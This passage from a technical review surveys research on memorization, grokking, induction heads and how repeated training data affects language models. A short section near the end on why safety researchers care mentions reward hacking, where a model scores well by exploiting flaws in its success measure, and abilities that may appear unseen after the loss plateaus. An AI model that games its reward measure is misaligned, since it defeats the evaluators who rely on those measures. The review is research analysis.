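|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The separation is useful but far from complete. The edit raised perplexity on general text by 20%. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized arithmetic problems or whether precise calculation uses narrow directions. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones, and it fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives.

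In their other test, they trained an image classifier for 300 epochs on data in which 10% of the images had random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 82%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. Memorized and general structure can evidently remain separable after hundreds of epochs, at least when the memorized labels contradict the general pattern.

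Memorized natural text is harder to separate from a model's general abilities than memorized random strings. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Removing the neurons for the random strings did little damage to the model, but removing those for the natural stories made it clearly worse at predicting new stories. They also proved, for a simplified network, that gradient descent is biased toward memorizing natural text by reusing general features.

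Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by inserting chosen passages into the continued training of existing models. They found that memorized passages depended on activity spread across the model and on its general language ability, and that methods meant to remove the passages often failed. Neither result fits the simplest version of the toy picture, where each memorized example has a single direction that a researcher could delete. General features predict most of a natural passage, so the model may need to store only the parts they don't predict.

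Ghosal and colleagues made the separation cleaner by assigning each document its own small set of neurons during training, which were active only when that document came up. Switching these neurons off after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen text, while validation loss matched that of standard training. The method worked in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It also worked better than removing the duplicates, so the models had also learned something general from the repeated text.

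### The missing test

None of these studies compares the features of a language model trained on fresh text with those of one trained for the same number of steps on repeated text. The standard tool for such a comparison is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active directions. Bricken and colleagues used one to extract thousands of features from a one-layer language model. One feature was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it but only 0.13% of the training tokens. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, far more than its size required, in the hope of getting cleaner features. This tests long training but provides little evidence about repetition.

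In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels, about 7.6 million tokens, and applied sparse autoencoders to every layer. They almost certainly made many passes over such a small corpus, but they don't give the number, and they trained no single-pass model for comparison. They found directions linked to themes such as gender, family and marriage, so general features can form in a model trained on very little text. However, their method could not have found stored passages, because they kept only directions that responded to at least five of their 665 test prompts. That would exclude a direction that responds to one sentence in one novel.

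The 2022 finding holds in toy models with a correction. Superposition survives, but whether the network stores features or data points depends on the data. No one seems to have directly tested whether repetition makes a language model store data points in superposition.

A proper test would also have to account for how unreliable the extraction method is. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations of one model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features matched. Features also depend on the amount of data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one model, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with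 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. If two language models appeared to have different features, the cause could easily be the autoencoders. Researchers would need several autoencoders for each model, all trained on the same large set of text, and would have to look specifically for directions that respond to a single training document.

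## Grokking: delayed generalization with and without repeats

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training examples. Researchers discovered it in tiny networks trained on a few thousand examples, each repeated many thousands of times. The networks improved suddenly on test examples after a long delay. When networks train on fresh data in a single pass, the improvement is still sudden, but the delay disappears.

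### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network received two symbols and had to output a third, with nothing to indicate that the symbols stood for numbers. It trained on only half of the 9,312 possible equations.

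Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. With batches of 512 equations, the network fit its training set after about 110 passes and generalized after about 110,000.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, each 1% cut in training data made the median time to generalize 40–50% longer. With larger training sets, the training and test curves stayed much closer together. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

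### The circuit behind the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

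It had learned to treat numbers as angles. Adding two angles on a circle wraps around automatically, which is what modular addition requires. The network turns a and b into sines and cosines, combines them with the standard identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and its score for each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 2πk/113.

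Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency k isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. This network used five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from its output, the loss fell by 70%, but removing any one of the five raised it significantly.

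Knowing the circuit allowed the researchers to track it through training. The network memorized until about epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies hurt performance on the training examples more and more, because the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with calculated ones. The seemingly sudden drop in test loss came only after these 8,000 epochs of fairly smooth internal change. It happened in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

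### With plentiful data

Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of data, and on some tasks they generated new examples at every step.

| Task | Distinct training examples | Sharp improvement on test examples | Gap between training and test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 1,300–2,600 (10–20% of pairs) | None in 40,000 epochs | Yes |
| Addition modulo 113 | 3,800–6,400 (30–50%) | Yes, after a delay | Yes, until the improvement |
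| Addition modulo 113 | 7,700 or more (60% and up) | Yes | No |
| Five-digit addition | 700 | Yes, after a delay | Yes |
| Five-digit addition | New at every step | Yes | No |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 512 | Yes, after a delay | Yes |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | New at every step | Yes | No |

Training loss in a single pass estimates test loss, so the lack of a gap between the two on fresh data is expected. Grokking in its original sense therefore can't happen in a true single pass, provided the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

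The sharp improvement needs a different explanation, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that it happens because the parts of a circuit are nearly useless without each other. While all the parts are rough, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so the gradient is weak. As the parts develop, each makes the others more useful, and learning speeds up. This is a hypothesis, but it does not depend on repeated data.

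Repetition alone doesn't cause grokking, since the addition runs with at least 60% of the pairs also repeated every example at every step and showed no delay. The delay appears when there are so few distinct examples that memorizing them is a serious alternative to learning the general solution, which resembles the pattern in the superposition experiments. Models also don't always generalize faster on fresh data. In Charton and Kempe's remainder task, models learned from a repeated set of examples but failed with an unlimited supply of new ones.

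### What sets the delay

The usual explanation of grokking is that a memorizing solution competes with a general one. An addition problem modulo 113 has 113 possible answers, so storing one answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. Storing the answers to all 3,831 training problems takes about 26,000 bits, and the total grows with each added problem. The rule for addition takes the same number of bits however many problems there are.

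Memorizing is easier at first because the network can fit each example separately. But it requires larger weights than the general solution to reach the same training loss, and weight decay keeps shrinking them, so the network slowly shifts to the general solution. With very few examples, memorizing needs only slightly larger weights, so weight decay barely favors the general solution and the network may never switch. With many examples, the general solution has the advantage from the start.

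If this is right, a network should also be able to switch back. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports that some networks that had reached 100% test accuracy lost much of their ability to generalize when they continued training on a smaller part of their data. The paper calls this ungrokking. With 800 to 1,000 examples left, test accuracy settled at around 70%. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach that accuracy, so the outcome depends on training history as well as on the amount of data. Later training on a small, repeated dataset could erode a general solution, which may matter more to developers than grokking itself.

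Weight decay is not the only factor in grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularization, but Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues suspect that optimizer instabilities can act as a hidden regularizer in such cases. The starting weights also matter. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object that inducing it outside arithmetic required far larger starting weights than developers would normally use. They add that the effect often looks dramatic because researchers plot accuracy, and that the loss curves are less striking.

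### How much a model can memorize

Whether a network memorizes first should depend partly on its capacity to memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in bits. They count how many fewer bits it takes to encode an example with the trained model than with a reference model that captures only the general patterns. By this measure, a model that learned the random locker code from the beginning of this reference would have memorized about 13 bits.

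"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" excludes generalization by training small language models on random tokens. Such data has no pattern, so a model can lower its loss only by memorizing. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The 3.6-bit figure comes from very heavy repetition. Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences. The largest dataset that Morris and colleagues describe for one of the models had 8 million sequences, so that model saw each sequence about 256 times. Even then, it had stored only a little over half as much as it did with smaller datasets, and they expected the total to keep rising with more epochs. The figure is best read as a ceiling, and a single pass would leave a model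 far below it.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text started to generalize better once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity. They describe this as the point where "grokking" begins, but they were comparing models trained on datasets of different sizes, so the result is double descent in the amount of data. It doesn't show that a model trained on one dataset would memorize it first and generalize later.

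### Speed matters as well as room

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found that a model large enough to memorize its training set does not necessarily grok. The paper measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on modular division. The training set for division modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize it. Models larger than this still generalized immediately rather than after a delay.

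Whether a model grokked depended on whether it could memorize sooner than it could generalize. For each model size, Song and Ye measured how many epochs it took to fit an equally large dataset with random labels, and how many it took to generalize on the real task. Small models generalized faster than they memorized and showed no delay. Larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more, and grokking began near the size where the two times were equal. Across ten primes, this predicted size and the observed size had a rank correlation of 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction.

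Memorization time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1f).

A dataset that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. This helps explain why larger models memorize a given dataset faster.

It also implies that grokking should become rarer as datasets grow. Song and Ye predicted from fits to smaller primes that no model size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. This was roughly right, as they still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, where the training sets had fewer than 20,000 examples. These results are all for arithmetic tables, and the offset changed with the training settings, so the formulas can't be used to predict when a language model would grok. They do suggest that grokking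 becomes more likely as models get larger and less likely as distinct data is added.

### The capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 training tokens.

If a good model still needs about 3 bits to encode an average token of new text, then 15 trillion tokens contain about 45 trillion bits of detail that general patterns don't predict. That is over 1,500 times the model's capacity, so the weights could hold the full detail of about 10 billion tokens.

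The comparison depends only on unique tokens, because a second copy of a text contains no new detail. The table applies the same two assumptions to other runs.

| Run | Unique tokens per parameter | Share of the text's detail that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens once | 1,875 | 0.06% |
| 8 billion parameters, 3.75 trillion tokens four times | 469 | 0.3% |
| Loopie, 20 billion parameters, 570 billion tokens four times | 28.5 | 4% |
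| 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens many times | 0.14 | All of it |

The last row is the setting in which Kim and colleagues needed very strong weight decay. Under these assumptions, a model has room for its whole corpus only if it trains on fewer than about 1.2 unique tokens per parameter. The threshold is uncertain because Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, and Song and Ye's capacity estimate is less than a quarter of theirs. A lower capacity would widen the gap in the first three rows. Models like those can't memorize their whole corpus, but they can still memorize particular parts of it, and whether someone can extract those parts is a separate question.

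### Reports of grokking in language models

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) wrote that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that a modified form occurs in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, trained for close to a single pass over its data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token.

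The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the training run. In each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry), they tracked the loss on 10,000 training texts and performance on benchmark questions. The checkpoints were poor at following instructions, so the researchers briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it. They counted a text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and within 0.05 of its final value.

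Li and colleagues found that different groups of texts settled at different times and that accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later, a pattern they call local grokking. The lag was longer for groups that settled later, and mathematics and code needed more "memorized" texts than the other domains before performance rose sharply. They found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalize.

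The routes through the experts also kept changing after the loss had settled. A text's route is the list of its most heavily used experts in every layer, and the distance between two routes is the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. Within a domain, routes became more alike, except in the last layer, where they grew further apart. The early layers changed most. The distance between mathematics and code routes showed no steady trend, so a general drift in the router is unlikely to explain the changes within domains.

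### What "memorized" means in a single pass

The definition is a problem because a text can qualify when the model has learned a good deal about that kind of text but could not recite it. Li and colleagues set the loss threshold separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the texts would qualify, and in one domain they tested thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

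In a nearly single-pass run, the loss on a text can settle before the model trains on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and write that earlier studies might have counted it as generalization. The texts they call "memorized" may just be the more predictable ones. Showing that the model had stored them would require comparing their loss with the loss on similar texts it never saw.

Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model almost always answered them correctly, so each group's average accuracy is bound to rise sharply around that checkpoint. They then matched each group of questions with the group of texts closest in meaning. The lags between matched groups could still be informative, but the robustness checks don't compare them with the lags between randomly matched groups.

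The expert routes are therefore the stronger result. Similarity between routes and the smoothness of a text's route from layer to layer each correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value. Training loss correlated much more weakly. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, fewer after Li and colleagues dropped those from before accuracy began to rise, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. They found the same pattern in a model with 55 million parameters, so it probably isn't specific to OLMoE. I think the network keeps reorganizing while its loss looks flat, but nobody has shown that it is moving from stored examples to general rules.

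In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize the OLMoE study for having no validation split and for fine-tuning the checkpoints, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on about 200 million tokens of web text. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in one point of grammar. They separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest.

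On five of the six grammatical patterns that passed the filters, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on phrases in the training text than on other phrases. In at least two of three training runs, the lag was larger than in nearly all of 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. This is a cleaner comparison, but phrases in the training text are likely to contain more common words, and a random split doesn't control for that. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the checkpoint being tested. The result shows that models master familiar wording before unfamiliar wording, which could happen without their memorizing the familiar phrases first.

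### Why safety researchers care

Grokking shows that, at least in small networks, a model's behavior can change after its loss has leveled off. Nanda and colleagues studied it partly because of abrupt changes in larger networks, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. If an unwanted ability developed the way modular addition does, a developer who tested the model during the plateau, assuming its behavior had settled, would miss it.

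Single-pass training doesn't remove this concern, because a match between average training and test loss is weak evidence about any particular ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss falls by 0.00003 nats, which is far too little to notice. In Nanda and colleagues' five-digit addition task, with fresh data throughout, the sudden improvement on one digit was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the improvement on another. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite studies in which robustness to adversarial inputs and performance outside the training domain changed after ordinary validation performance had settled.

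Measures of hidden progress could in principle warn of a sudden jump in ability. So far, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could watch them emerge, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Such measures are therefore not much help with an ability that nobody has yet seen. The case for sudden changes in a model's *goals* is even weaker. None of these experiments measured goals, and the evidence on misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning comes from a different kind of training.

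### Models trained for a few epochs

Grokking across a whole large corpus is very unlikely when the corpus is repeated about four times. The model can't fit all of its training text, so it never reaches the point where it has finished memorizing and might begin to generalize. Four passes are also far too few. Power and colleagues' network had not fitted its few thousand equations after four epochs, and it took about 110,000 epochs to generalize.

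This also weakens the suggestion in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that, when data is scarce, training for much longer on the same text might help a model get past the "data wall" and reach a general solution. The arithmetic experiments show that longer training can produce a general solution when one compact rule explains every example. Natural text has no such rule, and in Chai and Xiong's repeated runs, too many epochs raised held-out loss. The loss might still fall again with much more training, but that possibility gives developers little reason to pay for the extra passes.

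Delayed generalization is more plausible when a small subset of the corpus repeats many times. A set of 10 million tokens contains about 30 million bits of detail, or 0.1% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, so the model has ample room to memorize it. If the rest of the corpus contains plenty of examples of the same skill, the model will probably learn the general solution without a delay. If the skill appears only in the subset, the conditions start to resemble those of the arithmetic tables. Nobody seems to have tested this in a language model. A direct test would track accuracy on the repeated examples and on unseen examples of the same kind, and compare the results with a run of equal length on fresh examples.

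The limited evidence from fine-tuning points away from grokking. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* examines models fine-tuned on worked solutions, which make it possible to distinguish a correct answer from a copied chain of reasoning. Performance on new problems tracked the accuracy that models reached on the training problems before they memorized the solutions. In a grokking network, that early accuracy would be a poor predictor of performance on new problems, because most of the generalization comes after memorization.

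## Copying, induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. It tends to appear very early in training, unlike grokking, but just as suddenly. Repeated data can damage it, make it appear sooner or make it fade, depending on what repeats and how often.

### How an induction head works

Research on in-context learning often centers on the induction head. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions a doctor with an invented name, which the tokenizer splits in two:

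Dr | Zor | vane | arrived | . | Everyone | greeted | Dr | Zor | ?

A model that has never seen the name can still predict "vane" by using two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the position after it. The position of "vane" now carries the information "preceded by Zor".
2. At the last "Zor", the induction head searches for positions that carry "preceded by Zor". It finds "vane" and raises the probability that "vane" comes next.

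The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for almost any pair of tokens, so it helps on documents the model has never seen. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain that the mechanism needs two layers because "vane" and the second "Zor" have no information in common until the previous-token head copies information about the first "Zor" to the position of "vane".

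### Sudden formation on fresh text

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. The gain was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed while the gain was rising, and the change left a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never developed much in-context learning.

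Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a head could search by the previous token without help from another layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed induction heads from trained small models, and most of the in-context learning disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removing a head shows only that the finished model depends on it, while changing when the heads form tests whether they cause the ability to develop.

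For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is mostly correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied random tokens and also matched words between English, French and German, so the mechanism can do more than literal copying. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute the ability to learn a task from a few worked examples to a different set of heads. Induction heads are therefore better supported as an explanation of copying than of all in-context learning.

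Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, provide a clean single-pass test. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters for exactly one epoch on 1 billion tokens of web text, and added existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to the analysis. Induction heads appeared abruptly after about

574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38 tokens,

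where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. With batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 410 million tokens.

Developers who repeat a large corpus a few times therefore have little reason to worry that induction heads won't form. Loopie's first pass covered about 570 billion tokens, and even 5 billion is less than 1% of that. The heads should form long before any text repeats, but whether they survive the repetition is an open question. A very small corpus could start repeating before they form. If the formula still applied, a model trained on 100 million tokens with the batches above would form induction heads only in its fifth epoch.

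Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many stretches of text contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and none formed at the lowest level. Induction heads thus depend on repetition *within* a document. Repeating the whole document in training has a different effect, because the model can memorize the text and gains less from looking back at earlier tokens.

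### Repeating a small part of the data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues measured that effect in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90% of these tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small random subset that the model saw many times. A subset of 1 billion tokens would appear 10 times, one of 100 million tokens 100 times, and one of 10 million tokens 1,000 times. The test text contained none of the repeated data.

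Repeating a large subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset very many times, but the harm was severe in between. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times. Its test loss then roughly matched that of a 400-million-parameter model trained on clean data, though another estimate in the paper is close to 340 million. Hernandez and colleagues call this equivalent size the effective model size.

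The number of repeats that did the most harm depended on model size. With 122 repeats, models of up to 100 million parameters performed almost normally, but larger models did worse, and those with around 1 billion parameters were harmed most. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed as if they were 0.55 times their size, and a model with 1 billion parameters performed as if it were 0.8 times its size.

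Repetition produced double descent within the repeated part of the data. The harm peaked where the training loss on that part approached zero, which developers can use as a warning sign. When Hernandez and colleagues raised the repeated share to 90%, the test loss of some models fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. At 50%, the test loss went through a long plateau instead of rising.

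Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from these runs and predicted significant harm from as few as two repeats in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That prediction assumes that models of every size are trained on 100 billion tokens. They expected less harm in practice, because large models are trained for longer and training past the peak helps.

### The damage to copying

To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row and measured the loss. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, several models copied as badly as models a third of their size trained without repetition. Measured by overall test loss, their effective size fell by a factor of at most 1.15.

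Two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data, at the point where repetition did the most harm, got no better at predicting a paragraph as more copies of it appeared in the context, even though each further copy should be easier to predict. The same happened with a passage a tenth as long, so the cause was not simply difficulty with long contexts.

The researchers also measured how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. This is called prefix matching, and it is the search step of an induction head. For 3% repeated data, the paper gives an average reduction of 32% in effective model size by this measure (a factor of 1.47), but another passage gives a factor of 2. Both exceed the factor for overall loss. Repetition damaged prefix matching disproportionately only when a fairly small share of the data repeated, whereas it damaged copying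 disproportionately at every share they tested.

The failures can be large on individual predictions. The table compares the probabilities small models assigned to the correct next token in names that had already appeared in the paragraph.

| Model | Token to predict | Clean data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" in "Potters" | Over 97% | Under 4% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
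| Two layers | "leys" in "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

These are selected examples, and the two-layer model trained on repeated data did slightly better on some other names. One-layer models have no induction heads, so they copy with separate rules for particular tokens, such as predicting "ters" after "Pot" if "ters" appeared earlier. Repetition damaged this kind of copying too, so its harm is not limited to induction heads.

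In one two-layer model, a head that used token-specific rules seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. Hernandez and colleagues tried to determine whether induction heads were weaker or other heads were interfering with them, and found signs of both but no clear answer. The link between memorization and damaged induction heads is therefore a correlation across many models, with a plausible mechanism.

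Some of the damage lasted into fine-tuning. A model pretrained on 90% repeated data at the worst repeat count and then fine-tuned on Python did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch, by a factor of 1.6 in effective size. This happened even though the pretrained model soon forgot the repeated text.

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary weight decay or stop training early, so their experiments can't show whether either would protect copying. Strong weight decay might, since it greatly reduced the harm from repeating a whole corpus in other experiments.

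### The same design with budgets that grow with the model

A fixed budget of 100 billion tokens gives a small model far more text per parameter than a large one. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* repeats the experiment with budgets set in proportion to model size, at ratios from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. It uses six model sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, and again draws 10% of the tokens from a repeated subset.

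The harm still peaked at an intermediate repeat count. Across 25 combinations of size and budget, the worst setting raised held-out loss by 1.0 to 4.2%, with a median of 3.1%. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small increase can cancel the benefit of a large share of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst case for the largest model matched the loss of a clean run with 67% of the compute. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have shortened training by only 10%, so training on them was worse than leaving them out.

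The compute lost in the worst case grew with model size, from 19% at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million. These percentages depend on a curve fitted to six clean runs, and each setting had a single run, so the existence of the peak is more certain than the exact amount of compute lost.

The worst repeat count was roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters N:

R_worst ≈ 2.31 × 10^10 / N^0.96.

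The number of repeats fell from about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens in the smallest model to about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens in the largest, and hardly depended on the length of training. The formula would give about seven repeats at 8 billion parameters and one at about 60 billion, where the formula stops making sense. The researchers recommend against using it as an exact forecast for very large models.

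### Why a small subset can do more harm than a second epoch

Consider two ways to train an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

| Data | Unique tokens | Average exposures per unique token | Most exposures | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus twice | 50 billion | 2 | 2 | Under 0.001 nats |
| 100 million tokens 100 times, the rest once | 90.1 billion | 1.1 | 100 | 0.2 nats |

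The first rise in loss comes from Chai and Xiong's law for whole-corpus repetition. The second is the rough difference that Hernandez and colleagues give between models with 800 and 400 million parameters. The second run repeats less by any average and has far more unique text, but it does more harm because its repetition is concentrated on a subset that the model can memorize.

Hernandez and colleagues explain the harm with simple arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token on ordinary text, and one half that size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, at the cost of performing like the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss becomes

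0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is lower than 2.0. Training can therefore favor memorization even when it makes the model much worse on new text. A second epoch on everything offers no such bargain, because a model can't memorize 50 billion tokens, and two exposures would not be enough anyway.

That arithmetic explains why the trade would lower the training loss, but not why memorizing so little text should harm the model so much. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the repeated subset takes up much of the model's capacity. At 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, 100 million tokens contain about 290 million bits of detail. Under the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues, this would fill 10% of the model's capacity. The worst subset for the 344-million-parameter model would fill less than 2%. The estimate is a ceiling, so the real shares are probably higher, but a lack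 of capacity alone looks like an incomplete explanation.

Linear regression suggests another cause of the harm from repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* analyzes a regression in which the model sees only some of the features that determine the answer, so the missing ones act as noise. Ten different examples have independent errors that partly cancel, so their sum has 10 times the variance of a single error, while ten copies of one example repeat the same error, so the sum has 100 times the variance. The model fits this repeated error as if it were a pattern. If the repeated subset is tiny, the model can fit it with a few of its weights and leave the others nearly intact. If the subset is large, each example has few copies and little influence. The harm is therefore greatest at sizes in between. Because this happens in linear regression, it doesn't require attention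 or even a neural network.

This resembles the toy superposition network in which five copies of one example displaced a general feature. It also helps explain why Sedova and colleagues recommended 15 to 20 passes over a scarce source. They measured loss on new text from that source, and repetition helped the model learn the source. Hernandez and colleagues instead repeated a random sample of ordinary text, and the model already had plenty of fresh text of the same kind.

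### When repetition speeds learning up

Experiments on artificial tasks seem to show the opposite. *The emergence of sparse attention* studies how a model learns to attend to the few tokens that matter, an ability that both halves of the induction mechanism require. In its simplest task, the input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the answer is a fixed linear transformation of the last one. The model has to learn the transformation and also learn to attend to the last vector.

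At first the model spreads its attention evenly over T vectors, so the relevant one receives only 1/T of the attention and the transformation is slow to learn. Attention can't improve until the model has learned part of the transformation. Once both begin to improve, each speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly after a plateau whose length is roughly proportional to T√d.

Two kinds of repetition shorten it. If the relevant vector appears B times in the same sequence, the plateau is about B times shorter. If one particular vector fills the relevant position in a fraction p of the sequences, the plateau shrinks by a factor of about

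√(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64 and p = 0.2, that factor is 1.8. The model first learns how to transform the common vector, which teaches it where to attend, and it then learns the rest faster.

The researchers also tested a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply its partner. Showing the queried token several times within a sequence sped up learning by up to four times. Querying two of the tokens more often across sequences sped it up by up to two times. In both cases, the test sequences had no such repetition.

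Too much repetition led to overfitting. If the queried token appears several times in a sequence, a model can succeed by choosing the most frequent partner token, without looking up the pair. This shortcut fails when each pair appears once. In some heavily repeated runs, test accuracy began to rise only late in training, as in grokking. The theory for the simple task predicts that the advantage of repetition is temporary, since varied data eventually leads to faster learning.

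These results are compatible with the damage to copying because the experiments repeat different things. In the sparse-attention tasks, a token reappears with different text around it, so the model still has to read the context. Hernandez and colleagues repeated entire passages, which a model can predict from its weights. They also measured how well models copied at the end of training, while the sparse-attention experiments measured how soon an ability appeared.

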